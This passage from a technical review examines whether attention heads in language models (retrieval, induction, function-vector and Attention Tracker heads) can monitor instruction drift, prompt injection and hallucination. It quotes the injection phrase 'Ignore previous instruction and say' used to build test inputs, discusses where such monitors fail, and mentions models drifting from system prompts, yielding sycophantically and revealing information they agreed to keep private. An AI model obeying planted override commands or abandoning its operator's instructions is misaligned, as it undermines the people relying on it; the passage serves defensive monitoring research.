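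DySCO's improvement depends only partly on which heads it uses. On LongBench v2 with 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 43.4% without DySCO, 51.2% with it and 47.0% when it used random heads to select tokens, so random heads produced nearly half of the gain. The choice of heads mattered more in a task where the model had to trace a path through a list of links. With 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised accuracy on that task from 19% to 33%, but only to 20% with random heads.

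Ye and colleagues also used the path task to see what QRHeads do when the model fails. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention, but their attention to it dropped sharply, much as accuracy did.

An alarm based on rank would have missed many of these failures, because the heads were still finding the right text. The amount of attention looks more useful, but it falls as the list gets longer, and so does accuracy. The published curves are averages at each length, so they don't show whether, among lists of the same length, the model tends to fail on those where its QRHeads attend less to the right link. Someone building a monitor would need to know that.

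DySCO's success doesn't mean it would reduce instruction drift. It favors whatever is relevant to the next token, which may be a passage in a document rather than a standing rule about tone. Any instruction it doesn't select also loses some of its share of attention.

### Rules that the model never copies

A model can follow instructions such as "Always reply in French" or "answer politely" without repeating any words from them. A copying head then has nothing to copy, so its score on the instruction is zero whether or not the model complies. An inactive copying head is evidence of drift only when a compliant reply would have to repeat something from the instruction.

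| Instruction | What a compliant reply copies | Use of a copying signal |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reference number KX-4471 | The number | Good |
| Call the product "AeroLite Pro" | The name, when the product comes up | Good at those words |
| Use the fields "sender" and "due_date" | The field names | Good at those words |
| Answer in bullet points | Perhaps a bullet symbol | Weak |
| Always reply in French | Nothing | None |
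| Answer politely | Nothing | None |
| Never say "Paris" | Nothing | Reversed: copying may signal a violation |

The signal from retrieval heads is most plausible for exact facts, names and formats with fixed wording. A format instruction such as "use fewer than 100 words" is closer to an instruction to be polite, since the model has to follow it without repeating it.

Ablation gives some support for this distinction. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) switched off retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the model on NQ-Swap and IFEval. In NQ-Swap, a document gives an altered answer to a factual question, and the model is supposed to use that answer. IFEval is a set of prompts with checkable rules, such as a minimum number of words, and accuracy here is the share of prompts in which the model follows every rule.

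| Heads switched off | NQ-Swap, retrieval heads | NQ-Swap, random heads | IFEval, retrieval heads | IFEval, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 10 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| 50 | 44.8 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| 100 | 39.0 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 48.9 |

Switching off the top ten retrieval heads lowered the model's score by 17.7 points on NQ-Swap, which tests copying a fact from the context, and by 7.6 on IFEval, which tests following rules. The IFEval drop was larger than the drop from switching off random heads. Gema and colleagues suggest that many IFEval rules require no copying. The drop might come from the rules that do, or from the model misreading the request. Switching off 100 heads lowered the IFEval score by about as much whether or not they were retrieval heads, so ablation on that scale probably just damages the model in general.

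On MemoTrap, another instruction-following test in the same study, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.1% with 50 retrieval heads switched off. MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction when a memorized phrase pulls it toward a different answer. Evidently, the model can follow some instructions without these heads.

All of these tests use single prompts, so none of them shows drift over a conversation. Copying often still works when drift is tested directly. In Kruthof's experiments, the models could nearly always restate the constraints that their proposals went on to break. Their retrieval heads could presumably still find the text, so a monitor that checked only this would have missed the drift.

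QRHeads don't depend on the model repeating an instruction, so they are better candidates for monitoring rules that apply to particular requests. If the system prompt says "For refunds, ask for the receipt first", a customer's message about a refund shares a word with the rule, and QRHeads may link the two before the model starts its reply. A standing rule about French or politeness applies to every message but usually shares no words with them, so heads that mainly match words are unlikely to attend to it.

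Even a rule with fixed wording can cause false alarms later in a conversation. Once the chatbot has ended its first message with the required sentence, its context contains two copies of that sentence. A retrieval head may then copy the sentence from the chatbot's own message instead of the system prompt, so the instruction share falls even though the model is complying perfectly. A monitor for such rules should also count attention to earlier copies, but only after checking that they are correct, because a head can copy a mistake from the last reply too.

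## Induction heads and function-vector heads

Retrieval heads reveal little about rules that the model never copies, such as "Always reply in French". Induction heads and function-vector heads might reveal more. Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the context, so they could contribute to drift by copying the wrong text. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, which might weaken as the model drifts.

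### The induction circuit

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If the context contains "A B" and later another "A", the head makes "B" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this behavior to two heads in different layers working together.

Suppose a chatbot signed its last message "Kind regards, Anna" and has just written "Kind" again. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the vector for "regards" includes the information that "Kind" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Kind" matches tokens that follow a "Kind", so the head attends strongly to "regards" and raises the probability that the chatbot writes "regards" next.

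The circuit needs both heads because a head scores an earlier token using only the vectors of that token and the current token. Without the first head, the vector for "regards" would not contain information about the token before it. This is why single-layer models have no induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model never saw in training.

To find induction heads, researchers use repeated random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again:

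induction score = (1/50) × the sum, over i from 1 to 50, of the attention weight from token i of the second copy to the token right after token i in the first copy

They average this over 1,000 sequences. A score of 0.7 means the head gives 70% of its attention to the token that would come next if the pattern continued. Unlike the retrieval score, this score counts that attention even if a sink receives more.

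The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head's output to make the attended token more likely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) omits this test because earlier work suggested that nearly all heads can copy to some extent.

### Function-vector heads

A model can also pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", it answers "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a representation of such a task. They score each head in three steps:

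1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task, and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and record the probability of the correct final answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the average from step 1 in place of the head's output, and record the probability again.

The head's score is the average increase in probability from step 2 to step 3 over many prompts and tasks. If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the increase for that prompt is 0.06.

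Adding up the average outputs of the top heads gives the task's function vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an older open model, and 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. They added the vector partway through the model while it processed a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. The vector for translating single words into French sometimes led the model to translate a whole sentence, so it may represent something fairly close to "write in French".

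The score depends on a head's output, so a monitor for these heads would have to read their output vectors. Their instruction share might stay the same even if the task representation changed.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They selected the top 2% of heads by each score, or about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and vice versa.

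This correlation can make an ablation misleading, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads with high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap, ablating either kind of head lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples, though ablating function-vector heads lowered it more. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

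Earlier work had given induction heads a larger role, partly because it used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues looked at how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure, except in the smaller models, although the difference narrowed as models got larger. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a few induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. Some of those heads may also have been function-vector heads, and abstract patterns may depend more on literal matching than tasks like finding antonyms do.

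This makes function-vector heads better candidates for tracking the task in a drift monitor, and induction heads more useful for detecting copying. However, the function-vector signal may be weak in some models. Llama 2 7B had very low scores compared with most of the other models.

### Copying as a cause of drift

Rising induction activity could mean that a chatbot is copying its own earlier replies or the other speaker's style. If an English sentence slips into a French conversation, induction heads could help the model repeat the rest of that sentence when some of its words come up again. They might also contribute when a chatbot starts to follow the other speaker's instruction, as in Li and colleagues' conversations.

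There is good evidence that repetition reinforces itself. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred before, and counted how often each model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it. In PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop started. Early warning depends on this kind of gradual build-up, but the study did not examine individual heads.

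The most direct claim about induction heads comes from a preprint that an author withdrew in December 2025, so it shouldn't count for much. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B to repeat a word up to 512 times. They reported that the induction heads' share of all heads' influence on the output rose sharply during the repetition but stayed fairly low on exam questions. They also reported that weakening these heads let the model repeat a word the requested number of times, up to 512, but one of their tables gives a result of only 118.9 for a target of 512.

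Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that the same loop can involve different heads. They gave Pythia models the beginnings of ordinary sentences and had them always choose the most likely next token, and 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then put two copies of each looping phrase in a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop. For each head in Pythia 1.4B, they estimated how strongly it favored the token that would continue the loop over the most likely alternative.

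Two heads supported the loop in both conditions. A third did so only when the loop arose spontaneously, and a fourth only when the prompt contained the repetition. In spontaneous loops, the two shared heads peaked only after a couple of repetitions, and many other heads contributed a little. Mahaut and Franzon did not select heads by induction score, but the delay suggests monitoring a few copying heads could miss the start of a loop.

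Other evidence for a link is mixed. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers containing induction heads with those containing neurons that respond to repetition. The two sets of layers partly matched in Gemma 2B but not clearly in a Pythia or a Llama model. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether loops come from repetitive training data or from the trained network. The two explanations are hard to separate because repetition in the training data also affects whether induction heads form.

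A chatbot that picks up another speaker's vocabulary may rely on different heads. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models assign a higher probability to any token that has appeared in the context, even a random one. Unlike induction, this effect doesn't require the token that preceded it in the context to recur. Switching off a set of heads they call entrainment heads weakened the effect considerably. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to whole sentences, which influenced both the opinions models expressed and their factual answers.

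Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in dialogue in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. Their version of Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of math problems when given all the information at once, but 65.9% when given the same information over several turns. They suspected the model was relying on guesses from its own earlier replies. When they replaced those replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, its predictions moved closer to those it made from the complete prompt.

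This shows that a model's own words can mislead it, but not that induction heads are responsible. Lin and colleagues averaged attention within each layer instead of testing single heads, and a wrong answer to a math problem differs from a broken standing instruction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model writes correct code only when its previous reply is missing from the context.

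The link between induction heads and gradual drift is therefore still an inference. A direct test would be to ablate these heads in long conversations and check whether the chatbot follows its instruction for longer than it does when random heads are ablated.

Even if the link exists, more copying is not always a bad sign. When a chatbot's earlier replies are all in French, copying from them helps it keep replying in French. A monitor would have to distinguish attention to compliant replies from attention to non-compliant ones and to the user's messages.

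### Normal repetition

The main objection to monitoring induction heads is that they respond to any repetition, including code, lists and quotations. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined them in Llama 2 7B using sentences in which naming a country twice makes sense. The heads attended to the earlier mention, most strongly when the surrounding words also matched.

Suppose an induction head gives 0.70 of its attention to the predicted token whenever a reply continues an earlier phrase, and none otherwise. In a 100-token piece of code, 60 tokens continue earlier phrases, so the average is 0.42. In a 100-token paragraph of prose, 10 tokens do, so the average is 0.07. The head works the same way in both, but a monitor with one fixed threshold could raise an alarm at every piece of code.

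Induction activity may rise as a conversation gets longer, even if the chatbot is complying perfectly, because there are more earlier phrases for a reply to match. It may also rise when an instruction requires repetition, such as ending every message with the same sentence.

One solution is to average only over tokens that continue an earlier phrase, which gives 0.70 for both the code and the prose. But if drift consists of repeating more phrases, this correction removes the signal. Counting repeated phrases in the text would then be simpler, and it requires no access to the model's attention. Kim and colleagues, for example, measure how many four-word sequences recur within 32 words. An induction monitor would be worth using only if it detected drift earlier than such a count, or detected copying that the count misses.

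### A fading task representation

The other hypothesis is that function-vector heads contribute less and less of the task representation as a model drifts. A monitor could record their combined output just before each reply and compare it with their output in the first turn. Function vectors are usually averages over many prompts, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts one from each prompt, which is closer to what monitoring requires.

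Heads found with examples may be the wrong ones to monitor for a system prompt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Since an instruction has no example answers to shuffle, they replaced the instruction with about equally probable text unrelated to the task.

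The resulting vectors raised accuracy without any instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Only seven of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples in the Llama 3.2 3B models, and only four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. The top heads for instructions also had lower scores, which suggests that more heads contribute. Davidson and colleagues warn that this could make task representations hard to monitor in realistic prompts, which often combine instructions with examples or a role to play.

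Timing is another difficulty. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took the vector of a single token from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt without any. In Gemma 3 models, this usually made the model perform the task only if the vector came from the last token before an answer. When the model had to give several answers, the effect often faded after the first, especially if each answer required a different task. These experiments mainly used a layer's whole vector instead of the output of selected heads, but function vectors gave results consistent with these.

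A low reading in the middle of a reply may therefore be normal, so a monitor should compare readings from the same point in each turn. A simple classifier could identify the task from almost any token, even where the vector could not make the model perform the task. It might still detect "reply in French" while the chatbot writes in English.

All of this work uses short, artificial tasks, so it hasn't tested whether function vectors fade during instruction drift. Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret. As Li, Campbell and colleagues added more examples to the prompt, the task vectors in Gemma 3 tended to get shorter while becoming better at making the model perform the task. In some Qwen3 models, the vectors got longer.

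## Heads that track the instruction

Retrieval, induction and function-vector heads are found with tests of copying, repetition and simple tasks. Hung and colleagues' method, Attention Tracker, instead looks for heads whose instruction share falls reliably when something diverts the model from its instruction. These heads don't have to copy anything, so the method could in principle cover a rule such as "Always reply in French". It also allows a direct comparison between a few heads and all of them.

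### Choosing the heads

To select heads, Hung and colleagues used the instruction "Say" followed by a random word. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences to serve as the data after the instruction. The researchers made a diverted copy of each sentence by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word. They ran the model on all 60 inputs and recorded each head's instruction share at the last input token.

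Each head then gets a score:

score = (μₙ − kσₙ) − (μ_d + kσ_d)

Here μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's 30 normal readings, and μ_d and σ_d are the same for its 30 diverted readings. The number k sets how wide a margin the head needs, and the default is 4. The method keeps every head with a score above zero. Here are two made-up heads:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
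| Normal readings: mean, standard deviation | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| Diverted readings: mean, standard deviation | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.08 |
| Normal mean minus 4 standard deviations | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Diverted mean plus 4 standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Score | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Result at k = 4 | Passes | Fails |

Head B loses more of its instruction share than head A, but it fails because its readings vary too much. Equivalently, the rule keeps a head if the fall in its mean divided by the sum of the two standard deviations is greater than k. This ratio is 4.5 for head A and about 3.1 for head B, so both heads would pass at k = 3 and neither would at k = 5.

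A margin of 4 is far more than needed to separate the 60 inputs. If the readings are normally distributed, a head that barely passes at k = 2 has an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher on these inputs. But the inputs are very similar and use only one wording of the attack, so the standard deviations are probably smaller than they would be on real prompts. A head can therefore pass at k = 2 with a drop too small to detect among the differences between real prompts, and a larger k guards against this.

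In all the models Hung and colleagues plotted, most of the heads that responded strongly were in the first few layers or the middle layers.

### The focus score

The focus score is the instruction share averaged over the chosen heads. Suppose three heads have shares of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 on an ordinary input, so the focus score is 0.55. On an input with a planted command, their shares are 0.21, 0.14 and 0.10, so the score is 0.15. The detector rejects any input that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, it would accept the ordinary input and reject the one with the planted command.

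The operator has to set this threshold, since Hung and colleagues report only AUROC. The score requires no extra run of the model, because the model computes these attention weights anyway.

The researchers tested the detector on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection combines five tasks, including grammar correction and spam detection, with four kinds of attack, for 2,000 inputs in total. The deepset dataset contains ordinary prompts and injection attempts but no instructions for them to override, so the researchers put "Say xxxxxx" before each entry. The table compares the focus score with a known-answer test, which prompts the model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the data and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it.

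| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection, focus score | Open-Prompt-Injection, known-answer test | deepset, focus score | deepset, known-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The focus score had the highest AUROC in every row. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks, reached 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection but only 0.75 on deepset. The attacks in these datasets are mostly short and blunt, though, and the focus score did far worse on Kawasaki and Lee's agent tasks.

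### Three heads or all 1,024

For Llama 3 8B on the deepset data, Hung and colleagues also varied k and compared the results with an average over all heads. The head counts below are calculated from their percentages and the model's total of 1,024 heads.

| Selection | Heads | Share of all heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | 100% | 0.821 |
| k = 0 | 855 | 83.5% | 0.824 |
| k = 1 | 438 | 42.8% | 0.825 |
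| k = 2 | about 106 | 10.4% | 0.906 |
| k = 3 | about 22 | 2.1% | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.869 |

The all-head average ranks an attack and an ordinary prompt in the wrong order about 18% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the three heads.

The all-head average still does much better than guessing. At k = 0, a head qualifies if its mean is lower on the diverted inputs than on the normal ones, and 855 heads do. So the diversion affects most of the model, at least a little. Hung and colleagues also found that the total over all heads was lower for attack types that succeeded more often. The earlier invented example, in which only three heads responded and the average had an AUROC of 0.53, was too pessimistic for this kind of event.

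Adding the weaker heads still hurts, because they contribute small drops along with all their ordinary variation between prompts. All the heads process the same prompt, so an unusually long or oddly formatted message probably moves many of them together. Averaging over hundreds of heads would cancel most of the variation if it were independent from head to head, but it can't remove these shared shifts.

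With only one head, variation in its readings can't be averaged out across heads. Suppose three heads were each as good as the single head in the last row, with independent and normally distributed variation. Averaging them would raise the AUROC from 0.869 to about 0.97, most of the way to the measured 0.986. The head with the widest margin on the 60 selection inputs also may not be the best on other prompts. With so few readings, a head can rank first partly because its readings happened to vary little.

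The 22 heads at k = 3 do practically as well as the three at k = 4. The larger set looks safer for a monitor. If one head stopped responding after a change of system prompt, the focus score would lose about a third of its signal with three heads but very little with 22. The experiment did not test this.

It also covers only one model and one dataset. The same k can keep a very different number of heads in another model, and if that model's heads are noisy enough, k = 4 could leave none. Nor does it compare the selected heads with random ones. In the retrieval experiments of Zhang and colleagues, random heads did worse than the all-head average, so the benefit probably comes from the choice of heads rather than their small number.

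### A system prompt of random letters

The deepset test uses the same instruction as the head selection, which could inflate the chosen heads' scores. Hung and colleagues checked this by trying 14 different texts in place of the instruction on their Qwen2 model. The AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979. "Say xxxxxx", the wording used in the selection, scored highest, but most of the others were close.

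Some of these texts were not instructions. The AUROC was 0.967 with "asfdsasd" as the system prompt and 0.965 with "today is tuesday", both higher than the 0.919 with "Tell me a joke". A model can't follow or disobey "asfdsasd", so the focus score must reflect something else, most likely a command in the user's text that draws attention away from the beginning of the prompt.

That is enough to detect injections, but it suggests the heads may be less useful for detecting drift, which can happen without any competing command. The heads might then keep their usual share of attention on the instruction while the replies get worse.

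The labels in these tests have a similar problem. An input counts as positive if it contains an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore shows that the focus score can detect planted commands, but not that it can detect whether a model is following its instruction, which is what a drift monitor has to do.

Hung and colleagues' "training-free" method does not train any weights or use an existing collection of attacks, but it does need labelled examples of normal and diverted inputs. These are easy to produce for prompt injection, since adding one line to a sentence makes a diverted copy, but there is no known line that reliably causes gradual drift.

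### Longer inputs

Dilution seems to affect the chosen heads less than it affects heads that attend evenly. Using Llama 3 8B, Hung and colleagues lengthened the data after a fixed instruction, with and without an attack. The focus score fell as the data grew, but very little compared with the increase in length. They conclude that the last token's attention depends mainly on the instruction's content.

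This is encouraging for long conversations, though the test used a single block of data and no earlier replies. Even a slow decline could cause a fixed threshold to miss drift early in a conversation. Suppose the focus score of a compliant chatbot falls from 0.55 to 0.40 over 30 turns, and drift lowers it by another 0.08. A threshold of 0.35 would catch drift at turn 30, when the score is 0.32, but miss it at turn 3, when the score is 0.47. The threshold should therefore depend on the length of the conversation.

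### Heads followed through a dialogue

No published study seems to have followed individual heads' attention to a system prompt through a dialogue and compared it with compliance at each turn. Li and colleagues came close in 2024, but they plotted attention for only one head in one model and measured drift in a different model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include some of what such a comparison would need.

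In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured both compliance and the attention of selected heads, but on single-turn prompts. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow its system prompt even when the user's request contradicts it. For example, a system prompt might forbid direct answers and require the model to respond with questions, while the user asks for a plain fact. Another language model scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1. To measure attention, they selected the heads in each layer that attend furthest back in the prompt and recorded those heads' instruction share at the last input token for 200 test prompts.

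| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance when the user contradicts the system prompt | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Compliance when there is no contradiction | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Selected heads' attention on the system prompt | 0.822 | 0.827 |
| Selected heads' attention on the user prompt | 0.099 | 0.095 |

Compliance improved a lot, while the instruction share rose by only half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues describe the shift as statistically significant, but it is probably too small to use in a monitor, which has to work on one reply at a time.

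Their choice of heads may be part of the reason. The system prompt comes first, so heads that attend to distant tokens will give it most of their attention almost regardless of what the model does. Heads with a strong attention sink at the first token also rank high by this measure. Heads selected by their response to a diversion might have changed more.

*Don’t Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan et al., 2025) selects the heads whose attention changes most when the user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt. Such conflicts are closer to ordinary chatbot use than a planted "ignore" command. The paper then fine-tunes only those heads to attend more to the system prompt. It reports that changing 0.0188% of the parameters of an 8B Llama model improved its compliance by 35.52%.

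The method did worse when Chen and colleagues tested it. Compliance with contradicted system prompts fell in all five of their models, for example from 0.61 to 0.52 in Llama 3.2 3B. This doesn't rule out monitoring such heads, since a head could be a good indicator even if it is a poor place to intervene. But the result gives some reason to doubt that these heads' attention controls compliance.

Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tracked models' behavior over many turns, along with the attention from the tokens a model generates to the tokens that define its goal (abstract on ScienceToStartup, 2026). When they cut off that attention in a Mistral model by limiting how far back it could attend, its recall of 20 facts fell from nearly perfect to 11%, and it broke the rules of its assigned character more often than it did under pressure from a hostile user. Both effects appeared at the turn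 when the researchers expected the goal to fall outside that limit.

Other models in the study kept acting on the goal while paying almost no attention to it. Low attention to the goal can therefore mean failure in one model and normal operation in another, so a monitor would have to be checked against behavior in each model separately. The cutoff also makes the goal inaccessible to the model, so it can't show which heads would give a warning while the model can still access the goal.

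Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, followed individual heads over a long conversation. They let three copies of a model talk without a set topic and found that the range of meanings narrowed even as new words kept appearing. In Llama 3 8B, some heads became more active as the conversation went on and others became less active, with the larger changes in later layers. If the test did not correct for the number of heads, about 51 of the 1,024 heads would appear to change by chance at the 0.05 significance level.

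Many of the strengthened heads behaved like induction heads. In 759 cases where such heads attended back to an earlier sequence, the model's top prediction was that sequence's continuation 61.1% of the time. Attention to earlier sequences also rose modestly over the conversation. This supports the idea that copying increases in long dialogues, but the study did not measure attention to a system prompt or compliance with one. The study does show that recording each head over many rounds is practical.

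*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) selects heads using the failure itself, in this case sycophancy, where the model gives up an answer when the user questions it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each head in Gemma 3 to recognize this behavior, then compared the 32 heads whose classifiers were most accurate with the 32 whose classifiers were least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, and the second spread its attention more evenly.

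A drift monitor could look for heads in the same way, treating broken instructions as the failure. Attention to recent messages might rise in these heads as the model drifts, which an instruction share would capture only indirectly. But the dialogues contained only two answers, and the comparison describes typical attention in the two groups of heads. It doesn't show whether attention differed in conversations where the model kept its first answer.

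### Pooled attention over several turns

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) also studies long dialogues, but it averages attention across all heads in the final layer. It counts the first three tokens separately so that the attention sink is not included in the system prompt's share. After training that discouraged agents from imitating their own earlier replies, attention to the system prompt rose, while attention to matching positions in earlier replies fell by 11% with shortened contexts and by 14.5% with full ones. This average could miss much of the signal because it covers only the final layer, and most of the strongly responding heads in Attention Tracker are in early or middle layers.

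*RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) takes the highest attention value over all layers and heads. In its examples, models attended mainly to the system prompt and recent messages, while attention to the user's earlier corrections faded to almost nothing. A maximum over hundreds of heads is high wherever even one head has a sink, which usually includes the start of the system prompt, so this result may not contradict the finding that attention to the system prompt declines. The examples are also limited to one randomly chosen case per task.

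*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) shows attention maps for failed cases. In one, a model that had agreed to keep some information private attended mainly to the latest request and revealed the information. Without maps of similar conversations in which the model kept the information private, it's hard to know whether the attention pattern was related to the failure. The models rarely failed because they forgot their instructions. When asked to repeat its instructions, GPT-4o reproduced them exactly in 61% of cases and came close in most of the rest.

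### Selecting heads with examples of drift

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up, because *StateWise* (2026) already provides suitable conversations, with 1,438 replies by Llama 3.1 8B in 240 dialogues. The model followed 88.7% of the active constraints in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth. Telling the model to write down the current constraints before each answer made compliance worse. One could record every head's instruction share just before each reply, apply the selection rule to replies that followed a constraint and replies that broke it, and then test the chosen heads on other conversations.

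The comparison would have to use replies from the same turn. Most broken constraints are likely to be in late turns, when dilution has already lowered the share of attention that any evenly attending head gives the instruction. If the comparison mixed turns, such a head would appear to track the instruction even though its share depends only on context length.

The default margin would probably be too strict. Real conversations vary much more than 60 nearly identical inputs, so perhaps no head would pass at k = 4. Ranking the heads by the ratio and taking the top 20 or so would avoid this, but the number to take would have to be tested.

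Attention to an instruction can also be too high. In *StateWise*, the user sometimes withdraws a constraint, and the model kept applying a withdrawn constraint in 11% of the replies after a change. A focus score that counted attention to the old constraint would be high in those replies, even though the model should have stopped applying it.

How much warning a monitor could give depends partly on how suddenly models drift. *From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory study of 26 dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B, tested instructions such as never using contractions. Violations appeared abruptly around the tenth turn rather than gradually. The early drop that Kruthof found in Gemini Flash-Lite was similarly abrupt. *From Drift to Snap* examined the activations of whole layers, not attention heads.

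An abrupt change should be easier to detect than a slow one, and it is more like the diversions that Attention Tracker already handles. If the heads change only when the model is about to break the instruction, though, the monitor can stop that reply but can't warn the operator several turns ahead.

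## Learned weights for every head

Instead of choosing a few heads, one can learn a weight for every head. Researchers have tried this for detecting hallucination and prompt injection, but apparently not yet for gradual drift.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues built Lookback Lens to detect answers that the context doesn't support. While the model writes, they compute a lookback ratio for each head:

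lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the head's average attention weight per context token, and N is its average weight per token that the model has written so far. Suppose a head puts 0.75 of its attention on a context of 900 tokens and 0.25 on a reply of 100 tokens. Then C is 0.00083, N is 0.0025 and the ratio C/(C + N) is 0.25. The head attends more to the context in total, but three times as much to each reply token as to each context token.

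Averaging per token would be useful in a drift monitor. A head that attends evenly has a ratio of 0.5 at any length, so dilution alone doesn't change the ratio. An attention sink at the start of the context can still distort it, because the sink's weight counts toward C.

To train the detector, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and human reviewers agreed with about 97% of its judgments on a sample of summaries. For each stretch of text, the researchers averaged each of the 1,024 ratios over the tokens and used the averages as inputs to a logistic regression.

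They then retrained the detector using only the heads with the largest weights. Each AUROC below comes from training on one task and testing on the other.

| Heads used | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 100 with the largest weights, positive or negative | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 50 with the largest weights | 0.823 | 0.803 |
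| 10 with the largest weights | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 100 with the most positive weights | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative weights | 0.744 | 0.730 |

Using all the heads worked best here, whereas in Hung and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, three heads clearly beat all 1,024. The two results are compatible because the logistic regression used here can give a weak head a weight close to zero, while the plain average in Hung and colleagues' test counts every head equally. Hallucination may also involve more heads than a blunt attack does.

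Fifty heads scored within three points of the full set, so a fairly small set can work if it has learned weights. But it needs both heads with positive weights, where more attention to the context goes with a supported answer, and heads with negative weights, where more attention goes with an unsupported one. A set of 100 heads of one kind scored about seven or eight points lower than 100 of both kinds.

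Using four neighbouring layers was a reasonable compromise. The 128 heads in layers 13 to 16 reached 0.812 and 0.782, better on average than any other group of four layers.

### New tasks and new models

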